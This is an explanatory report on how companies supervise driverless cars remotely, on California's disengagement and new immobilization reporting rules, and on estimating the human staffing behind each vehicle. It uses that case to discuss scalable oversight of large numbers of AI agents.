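# What the Remote Supervision of Driverless Cars Teaches About Overseeing Many AI Agents

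## How people supervise driverless cars from a distance, and what scalable oversight means

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks keep people on duty in operations centers, some of them in another country, to help the vehicles. A vehicle that meets something unusual on the road can send one of these people a question. Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers in six US cities, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 people on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

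Researchers in AI safety face a related problem. Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software with little step-by-step direction, and nobody has enough staff to watch each one. Scalable oversight is the research field that studies this problem, among others. Driverless cars give researchers a case to study outside the laboratory, since a few people already supervise many cars on public roads and regulators collect some records of the results.

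### The terms

The definitions used here come from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test and deploy autonomous vehicles. The DMV adopted them on April 28, 2026, in its *Order to Adopt*. For the two remote jobs, it followed J3016, the driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE International, after companies objected that an earlier draft did not match industry practice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

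An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is there, and planning maneuvers. It does not include choosing a destination or scheduling a trip.

A remote driver performs part or all of that task in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, and may set it a new goal, but does not drive. Waymo calls its remote assistants agents, Zoox calls them tacticians, Aurora calls them specialists, and Tesla calls them operators. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, illustrates both jobs in an interview about the standard, using the example of a vehicle that needs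 help to complete a passing maneuver. If someone at the operations center works the steering and brakes with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3 on SAE's scale, where the automation drives but may rely on a person to take over. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4, where the automation must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop on its own.

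That stop is called the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Parking at the roadside is the obvious example, but the California definition does not specify a good place to stop. A stop in a traffic lane can become what the DMV calls an immobilization, in which the driverless vehicle cannot continue and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Under that definition, a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then moves off on a remote assistant's advice does not count as immobilized.

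Remote assistants in California cannot steer a driverless car, but they can stop it. Their role is therefore slightly larger than companies suggest when they describe remote assistance as advice only. Under the state's testing rules, an assistant must be able to immobilize the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its path, and must follow the instructions of police and other first responders.

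### One request at Waymo

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent driverless vehicle companies a list of questions about remote assistance. Seven replies are public, from Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo's reply, dated February 17, gives the fullest account of what happens to a single request.

The automated driving system may request remote assistance when a scene is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. Waymo's software matches the request with an available remote assistant certified for that type of question. Requests range from checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

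The assistant reviews the request and enters a response. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including the transmission delay. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for centers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Meanwhile, the automated driving system keeps driving and working on the problem that prompted the request. Waymo says the system resolves the problem before the assistant does in the "vast majority" of cases.

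If advice does arrive, the system checks it against current road conditions and can accept, delay or reject it. In a filmed example Waymo points to, the car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it merge back into the road, and the car does. The assistant then returns to the "work assignment pool" and waits for the next request, which may come from any vehicle in the fleet, since nobody at Waymo is assigned a particular group of cars to watch.

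Anyone planning a similar arrangement needs to know how often the vehicle has to wait, because this matters a good deal. When a vehicle makes a blocking request, it waits for staff to reply before it proceeds, which delays its passengers and perhaps the traffic behind. A request that the vehicle resolves itself delays no one, though it may still take up some staff time if an assistant has already opened it. Waymo described the split between these two kinds of request only in words and withheld the numbers as confidential.

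Harder cases go to a senior group, the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, the team can also use a tool that prompts it to roll forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey. The tool is close to the border between the two definitions because a person decides that the car should move and leaves it little to decide about how.

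### How other companies differ

Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its tacticians monitor the vehicles in its fleet and give guidance when a vehicle requests it. Tacticians can see and hear what the automated driving system picks up, and can see what it plans to do next. On paper, this job differs from that of Waymo's assistants, who the company stresses do not monitor at all. The difference in practice is hard to judge, because Zoox also wrote that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a request arrives, and it did not explain what the monitoring consists of. A tactician who actively watches vehicles could notice a problem that a vehicle had failed to report, but one who merely has a fleet map on a screen probably could not.

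Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving. Its operators normally wait for help requests in a queue, as Waymo's do, and can advise the vehicle, change its path, nudge it a short distance forward or back, or reboot its systems. If all of that fails, an operator may drive the vehicle directly. The vehicle must be moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes over, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that a stuck vehicle can get out of the way without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to reach it. But the driving then depends on the video link and the operator's reactions, which remote assistance is meant to avoid. In California, a remote driver needs an individual permit and a clean driving record, while a remote assistant needs a valid license plus training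 and certification for each type of request.

The remaining companies work more like Waymo, though they differ in who proposes the plan. Motional's vehicle stops and sends a proposal with its request, and the person approves it or suggests another. At May Mobility, the remote assistant can suggest or approve maneuvers outside the vehicle's pre-approved behavior. If no one answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck is designed to carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A late answer should therefore delay the truck without making it less safe, provided the truck has detected that it needs help.

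The questions that remote staff handle also change. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after Motional improved how its vehicles change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share had fallen to about 6 percent. A company that trained its staff for the typical request of 2022 would have had to retrain them.

### Who writes the public record

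The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes most of the existing records, though no single source covers all of this.

| Record | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports (until April 2026) | Companies, yearly, for the DMV | Miles driven in testing, and switch-offs of autonomous mode for a failure or for safety |
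| Immobilization reports (under the 2026 rules) | Companies, for the DMV | Where a driverless vehicle got stuck in a lane, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle; testing and commercial service |
| Letters to Senator Markey | Companies | How remote assistance works, who does it, and how they train |
| Filings with the California Public Utilities Commission | Companies that want to carry passengers, and public bodies that object | The case for and against allowing a service |
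| Crash reports | Companies, for the federal road safety regulator NHTSA | Individual crashes, in every state |
| Federal investigations | NHTSA | The cause of a particular failure, and the remedy |

Companies wrote most of these sources, which limits what the sources can show. The letters are the best description of how the work is organized, but they are public replies to a critic, Senator Markey. He had asked how often vehicles request assistance, per mile or per trip, and none of the seven companies gave a figure. Only Waymo gave the number of people on duty. Waymo also reported that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its program in 2025 and checked, among other things, whether the staff were really doing remote assistance and not remote driving.

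The California State Assembly paper describes an October 2023 crash in which a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging when showing it to officials.

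Filings at the Public Utilities Commission are useful because parties other than the companies contribute to them. The DMV's new rules don't change the commission's own requirements for robotaxi companies, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the commission to refuse Waymo permission for commercial service throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about stopped and erratic vehicles, with blockages that seemed to last from minutes to hours. It also warned that the calls probably captured only a fraction of the stops, because most of the reported ones happened late at night, when few people were around to see them. The calls record what people saw from the street, but the agency presenting them opposed the application, and neither the calls nor the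 companies' reports are a full count.

Federal investigators examine individual failures in the most depth. After a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, NHTSA traced the crash to a diagnostic check that could treat a trivial rounding discrepancy as an error in the vehicle's location. The automated driving system shut down, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds, too quickly for remote assistance to help. Waymo likewise says that its own remote assistance is not designed for avoiding collisions.

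### Two problems under one name

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper describes a designer who knows what the system ought to do, or can find out by asking someone, but cannot practically do so often. The system then has to guess what to do from a small number of checks, and a wrong guess may cause harm. In the paper's example, an office cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. The people in the office can say whether they have lost anything, but they won't tolerate being asked every few minutes.

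Six years later, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used the phrase to emphasize a different difficulty, that of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A person supervising such systems may have plenty of time and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

To study this before such systems existed, Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then check the results, though this first trial used an answer key instead. The researchers hired ten people, five for each of two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions, and let them question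 an unreliable chat assistant. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was very small, and the researchers left out one participant in each group who did too well unaided for the design to make sense. It showed that the method was workable, but gave little evidence of how well it would work with models much stronger than those of 2022.

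The first paper describes a shortage of competent supervisors, who are too few or too expensive for the number of decisions. The second describes a different problem, in which supervisors cannot judge the work and hiring more of them does not help. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both problems under one heading, as the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Both early papers dealt largely with training AI systems, where human judgments shape what a model learns, whereas a remote assistant helps a system already in operation. In a broad sense that covers both, scalable oversight means methods that keep human supervision effective as AI systems grow more numerous or more capable than their supervisors.

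A shortage of time can leave people unable to do a task they are otherwise capable of, as one of the sandwiching tasks shows. Participants answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, which an educated adult can read and understand in 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers allowed only five minutes, so participants needed the model's help with a task well within their ability. An overloaded supervisor is in a similar position when asked to approve something they could have judged with more time.

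Driverless cars are mainly relevant to the first shortage. Remote assistants hold driving licenses, and they can answer most of the questions a car sends them by looking, such as whether a lane is blocked or which way around an obstacle is clear. They sometimes get it wrong, but seldom because the question is beyond human understanding. The harder questions are how many people to have on duty, how fast they must answer, and what happens when too many vehicles need help at once.

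There is some reason to think AI agents will run into this shortage of attention first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They cite AI company staff who admit they no longer read the code their models write, and their own analysis of open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. This is decent evidence that attention is already stretched, but much weaker evidence about when the output will become too difficult for experts, so the order of the two shortages remains a forecast.

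Bodkin and colleagues add that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. They quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on a stage of AI adoption that Anthropic is "pushing toward", in which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception". Waymo's remote assistants already work this way, since they attend to a car only when it sends a request. But a remote assistant can answer after a look at the road, while a software engineer asked to approve an agent's work may have to read several hundred lines of code to give an equally good answer.

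## Counting interventions: what California's disengagement reports measured

The simplest way to measure how much supervision a machine needs is to count how often a person steps in. California did this for self-driving cars from 2014 until April 2026 by requiring companies testing on its public roads to report each disengagement. News outlets and campaigners divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and used the result, "miles per disengagement", to compare companies. The DMV advised against this, writing in *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across different companies". It abolished the reports a year later.

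Most of the faults in California's disengagement count would also affect a company's count of how often its staff interrupt AI agents.

### What companies had to report

California's first testing rules took effect in September 2014 and required a driver behind the wheel. Rules for testing with nobody at the wheel followed on April 2, 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Disengagement reporting came to cover both kinds of testing.

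As of 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement by why autonomous mode was switched off. With a test driver in the car, a switch-off counted if it happened because the car or the driver detected a failure of the autonomous technology, or because safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". With nobody at the wheel, it counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

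Each company filed one report a year, covering the twelve months to November 30. For each disengagement, it had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it, explain the cause in plain language, and give the type of road and whether a driver was aboard. It also listed the autonomous miles each vehicle had driven each month.

Remote assistance mostly fell outside this definition. If a car requested advice, received it and drove on, its autonomous mode stayed on throughout, so on a plain reading the company had nothing to report.

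The rule also left companies a good deal of discretion, mostly over what "requires" meant. A test driver might take the wheel when a cyclist wobbled, even though the car would probably have given the cyclist enough room. The company then had to decide whether safety had required the takeover. Software faults raised a similar question. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton explained that modern software constantly runs diagnostic checks on itself, and that other code usually handles a failed check without any danger. During testing, engineers have the car disengage anyway, to be safe.

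### The figures, and what the companies said about them

In the reports for 2018, Waymo's average rose from about 5,600 miles per disengagement to about 11,000, and Waymo announced the improvement in a blog post. For 2019 it reported 13,219 miles, just ahead of Cruise at 12,221. Apple reported about 118 miles, up from roughly one the year before.

When those 2019 figures came out, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do, as Claims Journal reported. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief technology officer, had just called the idea that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial service "a myth". Vogt wanted regulators and companies to review large amounts of raw video instead. Chris Urmson, who ran Aurora, thought the quality of the miles driven mattered more than the disengagement rate.

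All three had something to gain from playing down the number. Waymo had been happy to publicize it a year earlier, and Aurora was moving its testing into simulation, with only 13,429 autonomous miles on public roads in 2019. Jim McPherson, an autonomous-vehicle lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but that others seemed "disingenuous", because companies weren't explaining their disengagements properly. Several of the objections hold up regardless of motive.

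The last reports covered the year to November 2025. Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog called it "frightening" that Uber would use the technology after so little testing and such poor results. It set Nuro's figure beside Waymo's 19,234 and Zoox's 60,682, the kind of comparison the DMV had warned against.

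### One car, three rates

An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. A test car drives 12,000 miles in a year, and its autonomous mode switches off mid-trip 60 times. In 30 of these cases nothing is wrong, and the driver simply wants to stop for lunch, for example, or has reached the edge of the car's mapped area. In the other 30, the driver is uneasy or the software has detected a fault. Engineers later replay those 30 in simulation and conclude that 6 would have led to a collision or other danger if the car had kept driving itself.

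| Counting rule | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Every switch-off | 60 | 200 |
| Switch-offs after a fault or a safety concern | 30 | 400 |
| Switch-offs that prevented real danger, judging by simulation | 6 | 2,000 |

The best rate is ten times the worst, though the car drove the same way in all three rows. The middle row is probably closest to the California definition, but a company that read "requires" strictly could argue for the bottom row, and a cautious one might report a rate nearer the top row's.

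Companies do replay takeovers like this. Templeton noted that test drivers learn to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, so many takeovers are unnecessary. He said Waymo used simulation to find out which ones had mattered. A replay might show that the driver had just been nervous, that another road user was at fault, that the car would have drifted out of its lane with nobody nearby, or that a collision would have followed. According to Templeton, Waymo's distance between necessary interventions was much longer than 11,000 miles, but Waymo had not published that number for a long time.

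Simulation also has a weakness, because the company that wants a good result builds the simulator. A record of every time the self-driving system was switched off, and why, would let an outsider calculate all three rates. A company using AI agents could likewise count every time an employee stopped one, or only the times when the agent was about to do damage, and the rate is hard to interpret unless readers know which it counted.

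### Different roads and different software

Even if every company followed the same strict counting rule, its rate would still depend on where it tested. In California, Cruise tested only in San Francisco, among hills and cable cars, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also drove in suburbs or on freeways, where drivers generally intervene less. It is therefore hard to tell from the near tie between Waymo and Cruise in 2019 which system was better.

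A change in the mix of roads can lower the published miles per disengagement even when the system has improved. Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles in its first year, 90,000 of them in suburbs and 10,000 downtown. Its cars average 9,000 miles per disengagement in the suburbs and 1,000 downtown, which makes 10 disengagements in each place and 5,000 miles per disengagement overall. By the second year the system is twice as good on both kinds of road, at 18,000 and 2,000 miles. The company is now confident enough to do most of its testing downtown, so it drives 36,000 miles in the suburbs and 64,000 downtown. That gives 2 disengagements in the suburbs and 32 downtown, and the overall figure falls by two-fifths, to about 2,900 miles per disengagement.

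New software can have the same effect, because companies use test fleets partly to try out versions they don't yet trust. Nuro's fall from 2,044 miles to 646 could mean that its system got worse, that it moved to harder streets, or that it was testing a new vehicle or new code. The two annual rates aren't enough to tell which. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so an outsider couldn't calculate a separate rate for downtown streets.

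### How far chance can move a small count

As cars improve, disengagements become rare and chance affects the rate more. Zoox reported only 20 in 1,213,646 miles in the final year. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k disengagements is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number.

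This gives a range of expected counts, from 12.2 to 30.9, that fit the 20 disengagements Zoox reported. If the expected count were below 12.2, the chance of 20 or more disengagements would be under 2.5 percent, and if it were above 30.9, the chance of 20 or fewer would be under 2.5 percent. Dividing the miles by these two numbers gives a 95 percent interval of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The table applies the same method to the counts that Consumer Watchdog took from the DMV's data.

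| Company and year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 740 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |

Nuro's decline is far too large to be chance, so something about its cars, roads or counting changed. The gap between Zoox and Waymo is also more than chance, but it doesn't show that Zoox's system is three times as good, because the interval doesn't account for where the cars drove or what each company counted. If Zoox had reported 30 disengagements over the same distance the next year, its headline rate would have fallen by a third, and chance alone could easily explain that.

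These intervals are probably too narrow. Disengagements tend to cluster, because a single software fault or awkward construction site can cause several, and the Poisson calculation assumes they are independent.

Zero disengagements over a short distance are weak evidence that a system is reliable. In 2019, Tesla reported one autonomous trip in California, a 12-mile drive around the perimeter of its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. A car that needed a takeover every 4 miles on average would still complete a 12-mile trip without one about 5 percent of the time, so Tesla's record did not rule out a very poor system.

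### The incentive not to intervene

Once outsiders judge a company by its takeovers, the company has a reason to want fewer of them, and its test drivers may feel that pressure. Urmson called this an "odd incentive" and imagined a test driver thinking, "I don't know if I want to just engage at that moment". He could have meant a driver who hesitates to take over, or one who hesitates to switch the automation on where trouble seems likely. Either would improve the published rate, but hesitating to take over is much more dangerous because the driver is there to prevent crashes.

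Urmson described a pressure but gave no case of a driver giving in to it, so how often that happened is unknown. It is still a serious concern because it could not be detected from disengagement reports. If a driver waited too long to take over and nothing went wrong, the company had one fewer disengagement to report and its record looked better.

### The miles that companies did not have to report

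The largest gap was that companies had to report disengagements only for miles driven under testing permits. Miles driven under deployment permits, which allow commercial service, were exempt. Waymo drove 61.5 million deployed miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly paper, and the disengagement reports did not cover them. All the companies together reported only about 22 to 23 million test miles for the three reporting years to November 2025.

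The exemption also skewed the remaining data. A company deploys the system it trusts most, in places it knows well, and keeps testing whatever is unfinished. As Waymo's service grew, its disengagement reports therefore covered a smaller and less typical part of its driving. By then the most important question was how often a car carrying paying passengers needed human help, and readers could not learn that from the reports.

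Testing was also changing, and in the final year nearly half of the state's 9 million test miles were driven with nobody at the wheel. A nervous test driver can take over in a second, but a driverless car that can't handle a situation may stop and wait for advice with its autonomous mode still on, in which case there may be no disengagement to count.

### Why the DMV dropped the reports

The California DMV said in its Final Statement of Reasons that it repealed disengagement reporting because such reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft rules had asked for a measure of system failures instead, so that companies would not have to report routine switch-offs unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed that a narrower measure would reflect actual performance rather than "conservative safety practices".

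In this explanation, the DMV described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the definition in the code, which the Assembly paper quotes, covers only failures and switch-offs needed for safety. In the invented example, the DMV's description would count 60 disengagements (the top row of the table), and the legal text would count 30 (the middle row). The DMV's press release for the last set of reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), used a third wording, "a technology failure or other concern".

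Perhaps companies had been reporting more than the rule required, and the DMV was describing what it received. If so, the DMV could have enforced its existing definition. The complaint about routine switch-offs is therefore a weak reason for abolishing the reports. Stronger reasons are that the mix of roads and the exemption for deployed miles would have distorted the rate whether or not companies reported routine switch-offs.

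### The case for the old reports

Even so, the reports were useful. Claims Journal called them the only standardized measure of the technology that the American public had. Some other states required no such reports, which was partly why Arizona and Florida had attracted testing. Twenty companies filed reports in 2018 for the previous year. In a statement that year, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Consumer Watchdog said that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology".

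A crude measure can still pick up large differences. Apple's 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 was less than a hundredth of Waymo's figure, and differences in roads and counting rules are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. A sharp change within one company, such as Nuro's, at least gives a regulator reason to ask what happened. The written descriptions in Waymo's report for 2018 also let Templeton identify a few disengagements that happened because the car had failed to see something, which is more useful to know than the average.

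Precautionary takeovers also show where trained drivers did not trust the car, and some of them are near misses. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive argued in 2020 for spelling out when a driver should take control and requiring fuller descriptions of what the car did. Those changes would have removed much of the discretion without ending the data series. As it is, nobody can compare a company's record before 2026 with its record afterwards.

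### The measures that replaced them

The new rules split the old report into several, and what a company must file depends on its permit. Under the schedule in the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly ones were due by September 30, so the new series is only a few months old.

| Measure | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
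|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for systems that rely on a person in the driver's seat |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for driverless vehicles |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles traveled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

A company must report a system failure each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the automated driving system from doing its part of the driving reliably. This applies "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't use a replay to argue a failure away. But companies still have discretion over what counts as a malfunction. A car may work exactly as its engineers built it and still misjudge a pedestrian. A strict reader would report that takeover because the definition includes degraded performance, but a company might argue that nothing had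 malfunctioned. Test drivers also still have an incentive to avoid taking over, because a failure is counted only if they do.

Immobilization reports do the most to fix the old selection problem because they cover commercial robotaxis. Until now, the DMV had learned of stranded cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly paper. Companies must report where and for how long each car was stopped, whether it was on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars got stuck within 50 meters of each other, as can happen when many fail at once.

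A company could reasonably count or leave out a car that drives off on a remote assistant's advice. The definition excludes it, but the California DMV's testing rules list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the options for reporting how a company cleared the lane. If such cases don't count, companies have some reason to keep trying remotely even when sending a person would be quicker.

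The rule on **hard braking** leaves companies the least room for judgment. A company must report when the automated driving system slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 meters per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. It must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, and "no recognized object" is one of the possible answers. Federal investigators had already looked into Cruise in 2023 after complaints that its cars braked too hard and other vehicles ran into the back of them.

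But a hard stop may be a mistake or the best thing the car could have done, and a raw count includes both without distinguishing them. The rule applies only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, so it excludes slower city streets. It also stops applying when a company moves from testing to commercial service, as under the old exemption.

The mileage reports now cover deployed vehicles, so outsiders can calculate immobilizations per mile for a commercial fleet. They still can't adjust that rate for different roads, because companies must give exact coordinates for a test failure or a hard-braking event but only a total for each vehicle's miles. If a company moved from the suburbs to downtown, its rate could get worse even as its cars improved.

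For a robotaxi in commercial service, then, immobilizations are the only new count that reflects trouble the car could not drive out of. Companies must also submit crash reports and any notices police write for traffic violations. The notices, which began in July 2026, have the advantage that someone outside the company decides when to write one.

None of the new reports includes a count of remote assistance requests. The reporting sections of the California DMV's testing rules mention remote assistance only for immobilizations, when the company must say whether it tried to move the car using remote assistance. The deployment rules require the same details. A company applying for a driverless permit must also describe what triggers a request, how fast its staff respond, and the average and maximum delay on the connection, but it writes this description once, for the application, and may redact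 parts of it as confidential.

The companies had declined to give Senator Markey their request rates, and the new rules do not require them to report those rates to the state. A robotaxi that requests advice twenty times a day and always gets a useful answer will look the same in the immobilization reports as one that never requests any.

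## Estimating the human time behind each vehicle from published figures

There is no public count of remote assistance requests, so outsiders have to estimate how much human time a driverless car uses. If a company says what share of driving time involves a remote assistant, that figure gives the answer directly. If it says only how many assistants are on duty and how much its cars drive, those figures give an upper limit, because assistants spend part of each shift waiting for requests. Cruise released both kinds of figure in 2023, while Waymo has released only the second.

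### Cruise in 2023

In November 2023, a month after the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service, the New York Times reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News, and a spokesperson gave CNBC more detail. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces much of both replies. Cruise said that a car started a remote assistance session every 4 to 5 miles on average, and that sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of driving time. Staff answered more than 98 percent of sessions within 3 seconds, and each assistant covered roughly 15 to 20 driverless cars on the road.

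These figures came from a company defending itself, but they can be checked against each other. If one assistant covers 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time, the assistant is busy 15 × 2 = 30 percent of the time on average. The same calculation applies to the other combinations.

| Share of driving time in a session | One assistant per 15 cars | One assistant per 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
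| 2 percent | Busy 30 percent of the time | Busy 40 percent |
| 4 percent | Busy 60 percent | Busy 80 percent |

Cruise would have failed this test if sessions had taken up 10 percent of driving time, because each assistant would have had more than an hour of work to do every hour.

The figures also imply that the average session lasted about 19 to 48 seconds, if cars averaged 15 mph. At that speed, a car covers the 4 to 5 miles between sessions in 16 to 20 minutes, and sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of that time. At 10 mph, the average would be 29 to 72 seconds. Vogt wrote that many sessions were confirmations that took seconds and that some took longer, so an average in this range is plausible. If sessions had lasted only 3 seconds, as one Slashdot reader interpreted that figure, they would have filled about 0.3 percent of driving time rather than 2 to 4 percent.

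The response time also suggests that Cruise's assistants shared one queue, as Waymo's do. If each assistant had been assigned a fixed group of 15 to 20 cars, at least three requests in ten would have arrived while the assistant was busy with another car, and most of those would have waited longer than 3 seconds. Vogt wrote that Cruise was "intentionally over staffed" to handle local bursts of requests, which suggests a figure in the lower part of the 30 to 80 percent range.

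Even the low figure may overstate the time people spent helping. Cars often opened a session before it was clear that they needed help, for example when construction blocked the planned path, according to the spokesperson's statement in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Vogt said many of these sessions ended before a person had looked at anything. The 2 to 4 percent may include these sessions.

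### The 1.5 workers per car

The New York Times also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, which critics could read as more than one hidden driver per car. Vogt replied that the number probably included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, among other jobs.

The two staffing figures also count people differently. The ratio of one assistant to 15 or 20 cars covers only assistants on duty at a given moment, while a count of workers normally includes those off duty. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for leave. If Cruise's cars had driven around the clock, the company would have needed to employ 0.21 to 0.28 remote assistants per car, less than a fifth of the reported 1.5 workers per car. On these figures, most of the labor behind a Cruise car was physical work near the car.

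By the same arithmetic, Waymo's 70 people on duty imply a payroll of about 300 remote assistants.

### Waymo in February 2026

Dividing Waymo's 3,000 vehicles by its 70 assistants on duty gives about 43 vehicles per assistant. This nominal ratio includes cars that are charging, being cleaned or parked in a depot, which rarely need advice about the road. The effective ratio is more useful because it counts only the cars that are driving.

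Waymo did not publish that number, but it can be estimated from mileage. Waymo said its vehicles drove over 4 million miles a week. With seventy assistants on duty at any time, the 168 hours in a week add up to 11,760 assistant-hours, so each assistant-hour covered about 340 miles of driving. That is equivalent to 17 cars averaging 20 mph, or 23 cars averaging 15 mph.

| Assumed average speed | Cars driving at once | Share of the fleet | Effective ratio |
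|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 79 percent | 34 |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 53 percent | 23 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 40 percent | 17 |
| 25 mph | 950 | 32 percent | 14 |

The average speed has to account for time at red lights and in traffic, so 15 to 20 mph is a reasonable guess for a service that drives mostly on city streets. More freeway driving would raise the speed and lower the ratio.

The effective ratio is an average over the whole week, so it will be higher on a busy evening unless Waymo puts more people on duty then. With 70 people on duty, the ratio cannot go above 43, because every car in the fleet would then be driving.

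The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which handles harder cases. Waymo did not say how big this team is, but it did say that about half of all remote assistants are in the United States, including the whole team. If the people on duty are split the same way, between 35 and 70 of them answer routine requests, and each could be covering up to twice as many cars as the table suggests.

When Waymo released the staffing figure, Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* summarized it as 70 people overseeing a fleet of 3,000. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) argued that the figure disproved the idea that these are "just remote-controlled cars". The argument holds even with the lower effective ratio of 17 to 23 moving cars per assistant. An assistant who never rested could attend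 to each car for at most 4 to 6 percent of its driving time, which is too little to drive it remotely.

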